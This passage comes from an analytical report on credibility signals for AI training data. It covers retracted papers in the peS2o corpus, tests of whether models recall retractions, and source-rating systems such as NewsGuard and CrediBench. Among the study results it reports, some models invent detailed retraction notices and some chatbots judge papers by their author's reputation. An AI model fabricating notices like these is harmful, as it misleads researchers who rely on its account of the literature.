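For 115 of the 145 confirmed papers, or 79 per cent, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. A model trained on peS2o alone could not learn that these papers had been retracted. But developers combine peS2o with web pages, some of which report retractions, so the proportion of papers without any warning in a full training mixture is probably lower.

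The peS2o developers could not easily have done better at the time, because the Retraction Watch data became free to download eight months after the corpus ends. Developers can now check retraction status for free. Gracia looked up a separate sample of 397 retracted papers in OpenAlex, a free index of research, which marked 392 of them as retracted.

#### Later citations and failed checks

Gracia also tried to count the papers in peS2o that cited retracted work after its retraction. This failed because only 3 of 3,001 papers checked had a reference list. Soldaini and Lo (2023) explain in *peS2o (Pretraining Efficiently on S2ORC) Dataset* that their processing removes references, so reading this documentation first would have shown that the plan could not work.

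A second attempt, with a new preregistration, used the sample from OpenAlex, in which every paper had been retracted for at least two years. Of the 397 papers, 212, or 53 per cent, had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The papers received 2,210 such citations in total, but one paper received 637 of them and the median was 1. A citation can criticise a paper, so these counts alone do not show that later works relied on the retracted papers. To check for reliance, Gracia had an AI model read 32 of the citations, but it could confirm only 24, fewer than the 28 required, mainly because publishers' websites blocked it. None of those 24 mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results.

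Anthropic's AI model Claude made all the judgements in the study, and no person reviewed those about retracted papers. This matters more for the 79 per cent figure, which depends on judgement, than for the count, which mostly depends on comparing titles.

### A small share of the corpus and a large share of some topics

The 12,229 retracted papers make up 0.03 per cent of peS2o's 38.97 million documents, or about one in 3,200. Their share of the text depends on how many are complete papers. A full text in peS2o averages about 4,400 words and an abstract about 190, according to Soldaini and Lo's figures. If every document has the same weight, retracted papers account for 0.006 per cent of the words if all of them are abstracts and 0.13 per cent if all are full texts. They make up at most a few thousandths of one per cent of Dolma's three trillion tokens.

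Removing so little text is unlikely to change a model's average benchmark score, but retracted papers are concentrated in particular topics. Zhou and colleagues sorted papers published between 2000 and 2024 into 326 topics. Research on micro and long noncoding RNA accounted for 0.39 per cent of all papers but 6.8 per cent of retractions, and human-computer interaction for 0.06 per cent of papers but 4.73 per cent of retractions. Journals retracted about 11 in every 10,000 papers overall, so these shares imply retraction rates of about 2 per cent for the RNA papers and between 8 and 9 per cent for those on human-computer interaction.

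The share of retracted papers can be even higher on a single question. Suppose a corpus of 39 million documents contains 20 studies of whether a drug prevents complications after an operation. Twelve find that it does and eight find that it does not, but five of the favourable studies come from one researcher who invented the data. Removing only those five documents changes the balance from 12 to 8 in favour to 8 to 7 against.

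Some researchers have dozens of retractions. Oppenlaender counts 129 for the German anaesthetist Joachim Boldt. If one person's invented studies all support the same conclusion, they form a consistent error. The small models in Krestnikov's experiments were far less resistant to consistent errors than to scattered ones. Nobody has shown that removing retracted papers from training data changes a model's answers. Gracia did not test this, and a related comparison on legal text found no sign that training a model on uncorrected laws made it favour the errors.

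### What models remember about retractions

A model might learn about a retraction from news reports or the notice itself, and then discount the paper. The best test of this uses models that cannot search the web, because everything they know comes from training. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three such models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. He chose papers that had attracted a lot of attention online and were retracted before October 2023, to give the models the best chance of recognizing them as retracted.

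| Model | Retracted papers recognised | Called not retracted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 29 of 161 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 25 of 161 | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 of 161 | 88% |

The models tended to recognise the same papers as retracted. All three recognised 14 of the retractions, whereas independent guesses at the same rates would have produced 0.5 such matches on average, so the models had evidently learned something about those cases. For 125 papers, none of the three recognised the retraction.

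The results may underestimate what the models had stored. The models often answered that the abstract gave no sign of a retraction, which suggests that they relied on the abstract rather than on stored information. Thelwall also raises the possibility that a model stores a retraction without connecting it to the paper's title and abstract. That would be unsurprising, since a paper and the report of its retraction are usually separate documents with different wording. A model can learn both without assigning a lower probability to the paper's claim.

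False alarms were rare. Among 34,070 unretracted articles, the models wrongly labeled an article retracted 55 times with the full text and 28 times with only the title and abstract. They gave about 49,000 correct answers in each condition, but nearly as many full-text answers were missing or unusable. Some false alarms included an invented retraction notice with a journal, a volume number and a list of papers the article had supposedly copied.

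Even a low rate of false alarms makes a model's memory a poor filter, because so few papers are retracted. In a set of a million papers, about 1,100 would be retracted. Given only titles and abstracts, models that perform like these would flag about 170 of the retracted papers and about 570 papers that weren't retracted, so roughly three in four flags would be wrong. This estimate is optimistic, because most retracted papers are much less famous than the ones in the test.

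The models also can't make up for this by judging the papers themselves. When Thelwall asked them to look for clear errors in method, Gemma reported some in at least 97 per cent of each journal's articles. In an earlier test, he and his colleagues asked ChatGPT to assess 217 articles 30 times each. All the articles had been retracted or were under serious suspicion. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or concern, and the model rated most of the articles highly, according to The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*.

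#### Guilt by association

Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes how Konradin Metze and colleagues asked 21 chatbots which of 132 references had been retracted. The list contained J. Boldt's 50 most cited retracted papers, his 50 most cited papers that remain in good standing, and 32 papers by other researchers with the same surname and initial.

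On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18 per cent of Boldt's other papers, compared with about 4.5 per cent of those by his namesakes. The difference suggests that the chatbots relied partly on the author's reputation. When the team questioned seven of the chatbots again three months later, some gave vaguer answers, such as that a paper was "worth double-checking".

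### Errors of search tools

Many chatbots look up papers before they answer, so when one repeats a retracted finding, the problem may be in its search, its database or how the model uses the results. Cleaning the training data would not fix any of these problems.

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Hammer, 2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers, ten of them highly cited and five very recently retracted. Each tool had to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarise the paper, say whether it was retracted and explain why. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five answers right for 8 of the 15 papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are built for researchers, did not get all five right for any paper. SciSpace's overviews presented 8 of the 15 papers without a warning, compared with 2 for Microsoft Copilot's.

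Hammer counted vague wording such as "controversial" as wrong, and the tools date from mid-2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current products. The research tools did poorly. Hammer suggests that several of them rely on fixed databases that are not regularly updated from sources such as PubMed, though the test could not establish the cause. Tay found a similar split in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* when he gave several search tools a question based on one well-known retracted paper. Ai2 ScholarQA and one mode of Elicit flagged the retraction, but SciSpace, Undermind and others summarised the paper without mentioning it.

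In some studies it is hard to separate memory from search. *AI misuse of retracted literature* put questions based on 93 retracted stem cell papers to three chatbots. ChatGPT-4o based its answers on retracted papers in 74 cases, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in 1. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the article behind a question, so DeepSeek's low count may reflect a failure to find the papers rather than caution.

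Errors are easier to correct in a search tool than in training data, because the tool can check each DOI against the current list of retractions just before it answers. A training filter can only use the list as it stood when the developers built the corpus.

### Late retractions

The median time from publication to retraction is 558 days at Elsevier and 1,568 days, or over four years, at PLoS. These figures are too low because they exclude papers that have yet to be retracted. Retraction Watch reports that a BMJ Group journal retracted a paper on stents nine years after a journalist raised concerns, and that an Elsevier journal removed two 42-year-old papers on cesium as a cancer treatment.

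A training corpus contains many papers that journals will retract only after training. Gracia counted 12,229 retracted papers in peS2o, but this leaves out every retraction from December 2022 onwards, including the record wave of 2023, so the current number must be higher. Updating a list of retractions does not change a model that has already learned from the papers. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example in which OLMo 3 7B confidently repeats a claim that has since been withdrawn. Developers can then retrain the model, try to make it unlearn the claim, or rely on a search tool to supply the correction.

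### What a retraction implies about the text

A retraction applies to a whole paper, but the reason for it determines how much of the text is unreliable. The middle column below shows the proportion of Gracia's 12,651 matches in peS2o whose retraction notices cite each reason. A notice can cite several of these reasons or none of them.

| Reason in the notice | Share of matches | Likely meaning for the text |
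|---|---|---|
| Errors or unreliable results | 27% | The main finding is wrong or lacks support |
| Paper mill or manipulated peer review | 22% | No independent expert checked it, and the study may never have taken place |
| Duplicated or manipulated images | 17% | The evidence shown is unreliable |
| Plagiarism | 11% | The content may be accurate, but someone else wrote it |
| Duplicate publication | 10% | The findings may stand, but they appear twice |
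| Falsified or fabricated data | 7% | The findings have no basis |

Up to a fifth of the matches involve plagiarism or duplicate publication, which wrong other authors or publishers, but the findings may still be valid. The main harm to training data is that the repeated claim gains extra weight, as with any other copy. An honest error undermines the finding, but it is no reason to distrust the author's other papers. Researchers who report their own mistakes may be more trustworthy than average.

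Retracted papers also contain sound material. The introduction may explain established facts correctly, and the method may be standard even if the data are false. A developer who deletes such a paper instead of labelling it loses these passages, although most of the information probably appears in other papers.

Some retracted papers may have nothing wrong with them. Publishers that uncover organised fraud sometimes retract hundreds of papers at once, and Chescheir, COPE's chair, acknowledges that these batches can include papers by authors who took no part in it. COPE now recommends that journals offer such authors a new review before publishing the retraction notices. Journals can also reverse a retraction, but Oppenlaender found only 98 reinstatements among 49,268 entries, 86 of them at Elsevier.

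### Flawed papers that stay in print

The absence of a retraction is weak evidence that a paper is sound. *Pub-Guard-LLM* (Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 1.5 to 2 per cent of all papers published in 2022 closely resemble paper-mill products. Zhou and colleagues found that journals had retracted about 0.41 per cent of that year's papers, for any reason. The suspect papers may not all come from paper mills, but if the estimate is roughly right, more than 70 per cent of them have not been retracted. Removing the retracted ones would reduce the suspect share from 2 per cent to about 1.6 per cent at best.

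Findings that fail to replicate are even more common. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a project in which only about 36 per cent of 100 psychology studies replicated, and another that could confirm only 6 of 53 landmark cancer studies. (Chauhan gives the number as 11, which is the percentage.) A failed replication usually leads to a new paper, not a retraction. One of Chauhan's examples is ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply of mental energy. A large multi-laboratory study found little support for it, but a retraction filter would keep most of the earlier favourable papers, which form a long and coherent body of work.

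Retraction status also misses papers whose investigations are unfinished or ended without a decision. RetractBase's *2025 Annual report* lists one author with 53 retracted papers and 162 more under investigation. A developer could give less weight to papers with an expression of concern, but publishers use these notices unevenly too. The notices make up 27 per cent of SAGE's entries in Oppenlaender's data and almost none of IEEE's.

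Chen and colleagues tried to fill such gaps by predicting which biomedical papers are at risk of retraction. Their model uses the title and abstract along with ratings of the authors, their institutions and the journal. The ratings raised its F1 score, which combines the share of retracted papers it finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, from 66.5 to 76.2. They also biased the model against low-ranked journals. An automated audit found signs of this bias in 46 per cent of the test papers, and no signs of bias against high-ranked journals. Giving the model related papers for comparison reduced the detected bias more than the other methods did, but lowered the F1 score to 49.9.

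### Differences between publishers, countries and fields

Oppenlaender's figures for nine publishers show how little uniformity there is. The rates cover research articles published between 1997 and early 2026.

| Publisher | Retractions per 10,000 articles | Median delay (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindawi | 320.0 | 480 |
| PLoS | 26.8 | 1,568 |
| IEEE | 17.7 | 41 |
| Springer Nature | 9.1 | 643 |
| Taylor & Francis | 6.5 | 758 |
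| Wiley | 6.2 | 940 |
| ACM | 5.7 | 189 |
| SAGE | 5.5 | 818 |
| Elsevier | 4.0 | 558 |

(The tenth publisher, IOS Press, has a rate of 283.8, but the publication count behind it includes only 4,032 journal articles, which seems far too low for a publisher with 1,671 retractions.)

A filter based on retractions would remove about 3.2 per cent of Hindawi's articles and 0.04 per cent of Elsevier's. Hindawi's rate is high partly because its journals had a serious problem with paper mills, and partly because Wiley, its owner, investigated and retracted papers on a huge scale. The data cannot show how many similar papers an equally intensive search would find at other publishers.

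Other differences come from policy. ACM, a society of computer scientists, describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high". Its first recorded retraction dates from 2020, although the records go back to 1997. Of its 354 retractions, 347 came in a single quarter of 2021, when it withdrew two sets of conference papers. Outsiders cannot inspect its archive of removed works. IEEE, the engineering society, retracts papers quickly but gives little explanation. Of its 10,094 retractions, 9,526 carry a tag for notices with limited or no information, so a developer who wanted to remove fraudulent papers but keep those with honest errors could not apply that rule to most of them.

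Differences between countries are also large. Authors in China contributed to about 65 per cent of the retracted papers but only 16.5 per cent of the ten publishers' output. Oppenlaender links this to pressures on researchers there, such as the demand to publish. Much of the gap also depends on the decisions of two publishers, Hindawi and IEEE, which account for 47 per cent of all the retractions. Around nine in ten of their retractions involve authors in China. Without these two publishers, China's share of retractions falls to about 44 per cent, still roughly three times its share of publications.

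Extending this signal from papers to countries would be a mistake. Journals retracted about 42 in every 10,000 papers with an author in China, so a developer who gave all such papers less weight would penalise hundreds of sound papers for each retracted one.

Retraction rates vary by field, from about 3 per 10,000 papers in physics to 14 in clinical and life sciences and 32 in electrical engineering and computer science, according to Zhou and colleagues. These rates depend on both how much misconduct there is and how closely people have looked for it. Retractions also lag behind misconduct, so a field that fraudsters have only recently discovered will appear to have little fraud.

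Retraction data is much safer for judging papers than for judging their publishers. Suppose two publishers each have 200 seriously flawed papers in every 10,000. One investigates thoroughly and retracts 100 of them, while the other retracts 5. The first publisher then has 100 flawed papers left, and the second has 195. A developer who ranked publishers by retraction rate would rate the second one twenty times better, even though its remaining papers are nearly twice as likely to be flawed.

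## Source reputation as a signal

Retraction notices apply to individual papers, and most of the web has no equivalent. Fact-checkers can examine only a small fraction of what appears online each day. Researchers and developers therefore often fall back on the reputation of the outlet. A source rating is a reliability score for a whole website, and every page on the site inherits it. Ratings take little effort to apply because one judgement can set the weight of a million pages, but a wrong judgement affects all of those pages.

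### How NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check score outlets

NewsGuard is a New York company that employs journalists to rate news and information sites. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria* sets out nine criteria worth 100 points in total. A site gets either all of the points for a criterion or none.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
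| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge | 5 |
| Names the people who create the content | 5 |

NewsGuard describes sites that score below 60 as unreliable. An analyst drafts each rating and asks the publisher to comment on any likely failure. A senior editor and both chief executives then review the rating.

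Adding up points can give very different sites similar scores. Suppose a large site publishes serious falsehoods but is careful about everything else. It fails the criteria for false content and responsible reporting, loses 40 points and scores 60, which NewsGuard calls "Credible with Exceptions". An accurate one-person site that hides its owner, editor and authors, mixes news with opinion and never issues corrections loses 42.5 points and scores 57.5. A developer who requires a score of at least 60 would keep the large site and drop the small one. This is an extreme case, since a site full of falsehoods will usually fail on corrections or headlines too. But the corrections criterion is hard for small sites to meet, because NewsGuard generally expects at least one published correction a year, even from a site that rarely makes mistakes.

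NewsGuard acknowledges that pass-or-fail marking can make scores less precise, and that good outlets in dangerous countries lose 5 points for withholding reporters' names to protect them. It also reports that more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after contact with its analysts. These improvements are good for readers, but some, such as naming an owner, raise a site's score without making its articles more accurate.

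Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website, rates political bias and factual reliability separately. Its *Methodology* describes the weighted scoring system the site has used since January 2025 and acknowledges that there is no universally accepted formula for measuring political bias. According to its *About This Data*, the site has reviewed 10,808 sources and rated about half of them "High" or "Very High" for factual reporting. A "High" rating requires strong sourcing and few failed fact checks. An outlet that no fact-checker has examined has no failed checks, so a good rating may partly reflect obscurity.

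Researchers often reduce both scales to two categories, reliable and unreliable. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* counts a site as unreliable if its NewsGuard score is below 60. For Media Bias/Fact Check's 10-point factual scale, where higher scores mean less factual reporting, the threshold is 7 or higher.

### Combining six sources into one score

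*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compares six sets of expert ratings and merges them into the Domain Quality Ratings, which cover 11,520 domains. Four of the sets came from NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check, the Iffy index of unreliable sites, and Ad Fontes Media, whose panels contain analysts from the political left, right and centre. The other two were a survey of eight professional fact-checkers and Jana Lasser and colleagues' compilation of existing lists.

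| Source | Domains rated |
|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 8,178 |
| Lasser's compilation | 4,767 |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | 3,216 |
| Iffy index | 1,388 |
| Ad Fontes Media | 283 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 60 |

The team rescaled every set to run from 0 to 1 and then had to deal with the gaps, since most domains had ratings from only one or two sources. A statistical model predicted each missing rating from the ones that existed. Principal component analysis then reduced the completed table to one number per site:

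PC1(site) = Σ aⱼ · rⱼ(site)

Here rⱼ is the site's rating on scale j. The method sets the weights aⱼ, whose squares sum to 1, so that the result varies as much as possible between sites. Scales that correlate more strongly with the others get larger weights. The result is the first component, which accounts for 68 per cent of the variation in the ratings. After rescaling, Reuters scores 1.00, the *New York Times* 0.86, Fox News 0.53, Breitbart 0.30 and Infowars 0.05.

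Leaving aside the Iffy index, which lists only bad sites, about 71 per cent of the ratings behind these scores are predictions. Five sources rating all 11,520 domains would have produced 57,600 ratings, but they produced 16,504. The fact-checkers supplied only 60 ratings, and the other 11,460 attributed to them are predicted. The published component also leaves out NewsGuard's ratings, because NewsGuard doesn't allow others to publish aggregates that contain them, though Lin and colleagues report that including them changes little.

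#### Agreement and shared bias

Before any missing ratings were filled in, the correlations between pairs of rating sources ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. Lin and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which is true at the top of the range, but at the bottom one source accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. Raters can also disagree sharply about a single outlet. Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, gets 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from the fact-checkers.

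Raters who agree on the order of sites can still disagree about a cutoff. At a threshold of 0.60, 80 per cent of the sites rated by the fact-checkers fail, compared with 29 per cent of those rated by Ad Fontes Media. Part of that gap exists because the groups chose different sites to rate.

Part of the agreement also arises because some ratings are derived from others. The Iffy index takes its sites from those that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as low in credibility, and Lasser's compilation draws on lists by other fact-checking organisations. Treating these ratings as independent overstates the evidence.

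Even fully independent raters could agree because they share a bias. Suppose each rater's score is the sum of the outlet's true quality, an error that all raters share and an error of the rater's own:

score = quality + shared error + own error

If true quality and each rater's own error have a variance of 1 and there is no shared error, two raters' scores correlate with each other at 1/2 and with true quality at 0.71. Adding a shared error with a variance of 1, such as a common preference for outlets that look like traditional newspapers, raises the correlation between raters to 2/3 but lowers each rater's correlation with true quality to 0.58.

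Merging the ratings doesn't remove a bias that the raters share, since averaging cancels only their individual errors, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. Science Feedback tries to guard against bias in its *Consensus Credibility Scores*, another merged dataset, by admitting only raters who commit to non-partisanship and whom other reputable sources already use. The second rule probably favours raters who think alike. The largest input list for the scores has 11,519 domains, one fewer than the Domain Quality Ratings, and is probably the same dataset, so Science Feedback may be merging ratings that others have already merged.

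### Extending ratings to unrated sites

A monthly snapshot of the web contains around 50 million domains, so the Domain Quality Ratings cover about one in 4,000. A developer who wants credibility scores for the rest has to predict them.

Some datasets use signals that software can look up for any site. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) combines two lists of problem sites with each domain's age, its popularity, how often fact-checkers have dealt with it and whether Google has flagged it as dangerous. The dataset covers only 2,672 domains and is meant for browser extensions that warn readers. If a score of this kind were used to weight training data, the weights would depend partly on popularity, even though the score is called a measure of credibility.

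#### Spreading trust through links

TrustRank, which Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen proposed in 2004 as a defence against search spam, starts from a short list of sites that people have checked and passes trust along their outgoing links. Its formula resembles that of PageRank, but only the checked sites, called seeds, receive trust from outside the link network:

T(v) = α · Σ T(u)/L(u) + (1 − α) · s(v), summed over the sites u that link to v

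L(u) is again the number of links leaving u. With n seeds, s(v) is 1/n for a seed and 0 for any other site. The constant α, usually 0.85, makes trust fade with each step.

Suppose the only seed is a national library. It links to a museum and a local history society, and the society links to a hobbyist's blog.

| Site | Linked from | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Library (seed) | nowhere | 0.150 |
| Museum | library | 0.064 |
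| History society | library | 0.064 |
| Blog | history society | 0.054 |
| Two spam sites | each other | 0 |
| Accurate site | nowhere | 0 |

Under TrustRank, unlike PageRank, spam sites gain nothing by exchanging links with each other. But an accurate site also gets no trust if no site in the chain of links from trusted sites links to it, so TrustRank can't distinguish an unknown site from a bad one.

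One careless link to a spam site can also undo the protection. If the blog's only link goes to one of the two spam sites, that site's trust rises to 0.166, more than the library's, because the spam sites keep passing trust to each other. The effect would be smaller on the real web, where the blog would split its trust between many links. The choice of seeds also matters, because sites far from them in language or subject will score low whatever their quality.

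#### CrediBench

In *CrediBench*, a paper for the KDD conference on data mining, Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues (2026) tested newer methods on a much larger scale. They built monthly web graphs from Common Crawl, each with over 40 million domains and about a billion links, and added the text of the sites' pages. By default, they dropped domains with fewer than three links, so the graphs exclude the most isolated sites.

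Their main test was predicting the Domain Quality Ratings scores of sites the model had not seen in training. A text model turned each site's pages into a list of numbers, and a graph neural network did the same for the site's position among the links. A final model combined the two lists into a predicted score. The errors below are for December 2024, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Mean error | Worst error |
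|---|---|---|
| Give every site the average score | 0.167 | 0.546 |
| GPT-5-mini, given the site's name | 0.162 | 0.765 |
| GPT-5-mini with web search | 0.158 | 0.719 |
| Earlier method using link features | 0.145 | 0.630 |
| Links only | 0.128 | 0.763 |
| Text only | 0.118 | 0.506 |
| Links and text | 0.111 | 0.611 |
| Links and text, averaged over three months | 0.107 | 0.515 |

Kondrup and colleagues summarise this as a fall in mean error from 0.162 to 0.107. The 0.162 is the error of a language model that barely beat giving every site the same score. Compared with the best earlier method, the error fell by about a quarter, from 0.145 to 0.107. Even that comparison favours the new method, because the team could rebuild only some of the features that the earlier method used.

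Links were useful here, although they predicted usefulness poorly in the crawling experiments. The graph network does more than count links. It did best when it used links up to three steps away, so a site's wider neighbourhood evidently carries information about its reputation. But that information becomes outdated quickly. In a separate test of classifying sites as credible or not credible, a model trained on November's links alone was right 74.3 per cent of the time in November and 54.0 per cent in December. With text added, accuracy fell only from 81.5 to 79.2 per cent. A training corpus that spans ten years of snapshots would need scores that stay accurate for much longer than a month.

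The best result on this second task was 85 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the best earlier method. That score is weak evidence about news sites, because well over 90 per cent of the labels come from datasets about phishing sites, which imitate others to steal passwords. When the team trained a model only on the misinformation labels, it scored 47.1 per cent on the full test set, slightly worse than a coin toss. Its F1 score of 32.0 is what a model would get by giving every site the same label. This shows that "not credible" covers two quite different things, and that a model trained to recognise one doesn't learn to recognise the other. Misinformation sites may still be detectable, since the test set consists mostly of phishing data.

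#### What the errors do to a cutoff

Even a mean error of 0.107 can cause mistakes when a developer applies a cutoff, such as a rule that drops every site with a predicted score below 0.50. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, this mean error corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.134. The middle column below gives the chance that the rule drops a site by mistake. The last column assumes a mean error of 0.15, which may be more realistic for small outlets because they have fewer links and less text, and because most sites that experts have rated are fairly prominent.

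| Score experts would give | Dropped, mean error 0.107 | Dropped, mean error 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 35% | 40% |
| 0.60 | 23% | 30% |
| 0.70 | 7% | 14% |
| 0.80 | 1% | 6% |

Of 10,000 small outlets that experts would rate at 0.60, the rule would drop about 2,300 at the lower error rate and 3,000 at the higher one. It would keep the same numbers out of 10,000 small outlets that experts would rate at 0.40. Large outlets mostly avoid these errors because a person has already rated them.

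The worst errors are far more serious than mistakes near the cutoff. An error of 0.515 would lower the *Chicago Tribune*'s score from 0.87 to 0.36, or raise Infowars's to 0.57. A gradual weight would soften the mistakes near the cutoff but do little about errors this large.

All these errors are measured against the experts' combined score, which a model largely filled in. A perfect result would mean that the software reproduced the raters' judgements, including any bias they share.

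### Language models as raters

Asking a language model to rate an outlet is even cheaper, but GPT-5-mini did poorly at this in the CrediBench test. Without web search, it refused to rate 20 per cent of the sites in the scoring task and 40 per cent in the sorting task, almost always because it had too little information about them. With web search, refusals fell to about 5 per cent, but the mean error hardly changed.

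Yang and Menczer (2025), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*, audited nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Larger models refused to give ratings more often, and smaller ones made more mistakes. The models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with those of human experts. This pattern is consistent with a shared error, which likely arose because the models learned about the outlets from similar text.

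All nine models also showed a liberal bias in their ratings of American outlets. When Yang and Menczer told a model to answer as a supporter of one side, its ratings shifted strongly in that side's favour. A developer could therefore change which outlets get more weight in a corpus by rewording a prompt, perhaps without noticing.

Weighting data by a model's ratings of outlets also risks creating a feedback loop. A model's rating of an outlet depends mostly on how the outlet is described in its training data. If developers use these ratings to weight the next corpus, outlets with good reputations gain share, and the next model will probably rate them even higher. The same loop would penalise unknown outlets, which models either refuse to rate or rate badly.

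### The charge of partisan bias

The alleged political bias of human raters has become a legal dispute in the United States. Andrew Ferguson, now chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote in November 2024 that NewsGuard had led advertising boycotts to censor "conservative and independent media". A month later he said it seemed to give major left-leaning outlets "a free pass", according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, accused the company of belonging to a "censorship cartel".

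NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical, since there is no liberal or conservative way to publish corrections. It adds that outlets across the political spectrum have criticised or sued it over low ratings. The argument is sound for corrections, but 40 of the 100 points depend on whether a site seriously misleads readers on important topics, and NewsGuard's staff decide which claims to check. If they check one side more closely, the ratings can be biased even if the criteria are fair.

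A gap between the average scores of left-wing and right-wing outlets would not prove that the ratings are politically biased, because the outlets may differ in credibility. Media Bias/Fact Check lists 2,153 sources with a right-wing bias and 939 with a left-wing one. The difference could reflect the mix of sites on the web, which sites people asked it to review, or where it places the political centre.

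A better check is to compare NewsGuard with raters chosen for political balance. NewsGuard lets researchers publish only five example ratings, and three of the five in Lin and colleagues' data are for outlets that often feature in this argument:

| Outlet | NewsGuard | Ad Fontes Media | Professional fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
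| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Ad Fontes Media's mixed panels gave Fox News and Breitbart about the same ratings as NewsGuard did, which counts against the claim that NewsGuard is unusually harsh on the right. They rated the *New York Times* lower than NewsGuard did, which fits the claim that NewsGuard is lenient towards the left. But three outlets are too few to prove much, and the scales are not strictly comparable. The fact-checkers were clearly willing to mark down left-wing sites, since they gave Common Dreams 0.03 and Raw Story 0.10, both below Breitbart's score.

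Mosleh and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, found that conservative Twitter users shared more links to low-quality news sites than liberal users did, even when only Republicans judged the quality. So the raters' politics can't explain the whole gap. But the study doesn't show that any particular rater treats any particular outlet fairly.

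#### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

In May 2025 the FTC ordered NewsGuard to hand over records on its ratings, methods and customers going back to 2018. In September it approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on a condition that effectively barred the merged company from using NewsGuard. NewsGuard produced over 41,000 pages of documents, then asked the FTC in January 2026 to cancel the demand, and sued in February. FIRE, the free-speech organisation representing NewsGuard, argues that the agency was retaliating against the company for its perceived views and worded the merger condition to cover NewsGuard.

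The FTC's formal case is about competition law and doesn't depend on whether the ratings are accurate. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson says the agency is investigating whether advertisers and their agencies illegally agreed to use shared lists to withhold advertising. He rejects the charge of retaliation, pointing out that the demand sent to NewsGuard was one of seventeen still outstanding and that the other recipients had not published the same kind of ratings.

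In April 2026 the FTC settled with three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, in what it described as action against collusion (FTC, 2026). The settlement bars them from directing clients' money based on views about the accuracy of news reporting or journalistic standards, unless a client explicitly asks. The FTC then dropped its demand for records, saying it no longer needed them. A federal judge denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because the company had not shown irreparable harm, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. NewsGuard appealed, arguing that the investigation burdens its journalism financially (MLex, *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe*, 2026). Appeal judges have since questioned its lawyer about the harm it suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The appeal still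 appears to be pending.

These orders bind advertising companies, so they don't prevent an AI developer from licensing the ratings. But they make relying on a single rater risky, because its income and methods can come under political pressure. The ratings are also proprietary, so a developer who used them could not publish the full list for outsiders to check.

### One score for many pages

An outlet's rating is an average, so it may not reflect the quality of an individual page in a training corpus. Lin and colleagues say that few if any outlets produce work of uniform quality. They note that the *New York Times* can be slanted while getting its facts right, and that low-quality sites often reprint articles from good ones, such as the Associated Press.

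The size of an outlet matters as well as its rating. Suppose a low-rated site has 10,000 pages, of which 6,000 are accurate agency reports and 4,000 are its own articles, half of them false. A high-rated site has 200,000 pages, of which 2 per cent are false. Even if both ratings are accurate for the sites as a whole, excluding the low-rated site removes 8,000 sound pages and only 2,000 false ones, while the high-rated site still contributes 4,000 false pages.

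Deduplicating a corpus before filtering it by source rating can remove every copy of a document. If deduplication keeps only a low-rated site's copy of an agency report, the filter will then remove that copy too. A developer can avoid this by using the ratings during deduplication to decide which copy to keep.

Ratings also go out of date. NewsGuard's criterion on false content mainly covers what a site has published recently or still features prominently, but a corpus may hold pages published fifteen years ago under a different owner. Some very large sites have no meaningful rating. NewsGuard does not score platforms that mainly host unvetted user posts, and Lin and colleagues excluded YouTube, Medium, WordPress and Blogspot from their analysis. On such sites the author matters far more than the domain, so a single score would rate a professor's lecture notes and a conspiracy theorist's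 blog the same.

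## Citation context as a signal

A source rating gives every page on a site the same score. Citations can help assess a single paper, because researchers who cite it sometimes explain whether its findings held up. The number of citations measures only popularity, since a citation that refutes the paper counts as much as one that confirms it. The citation context, which is the sentence around each citation, could be a credibility signal because it can show whether the citing team supports the work, disputes it or merely mentions it.

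### Citation counts and failed replications

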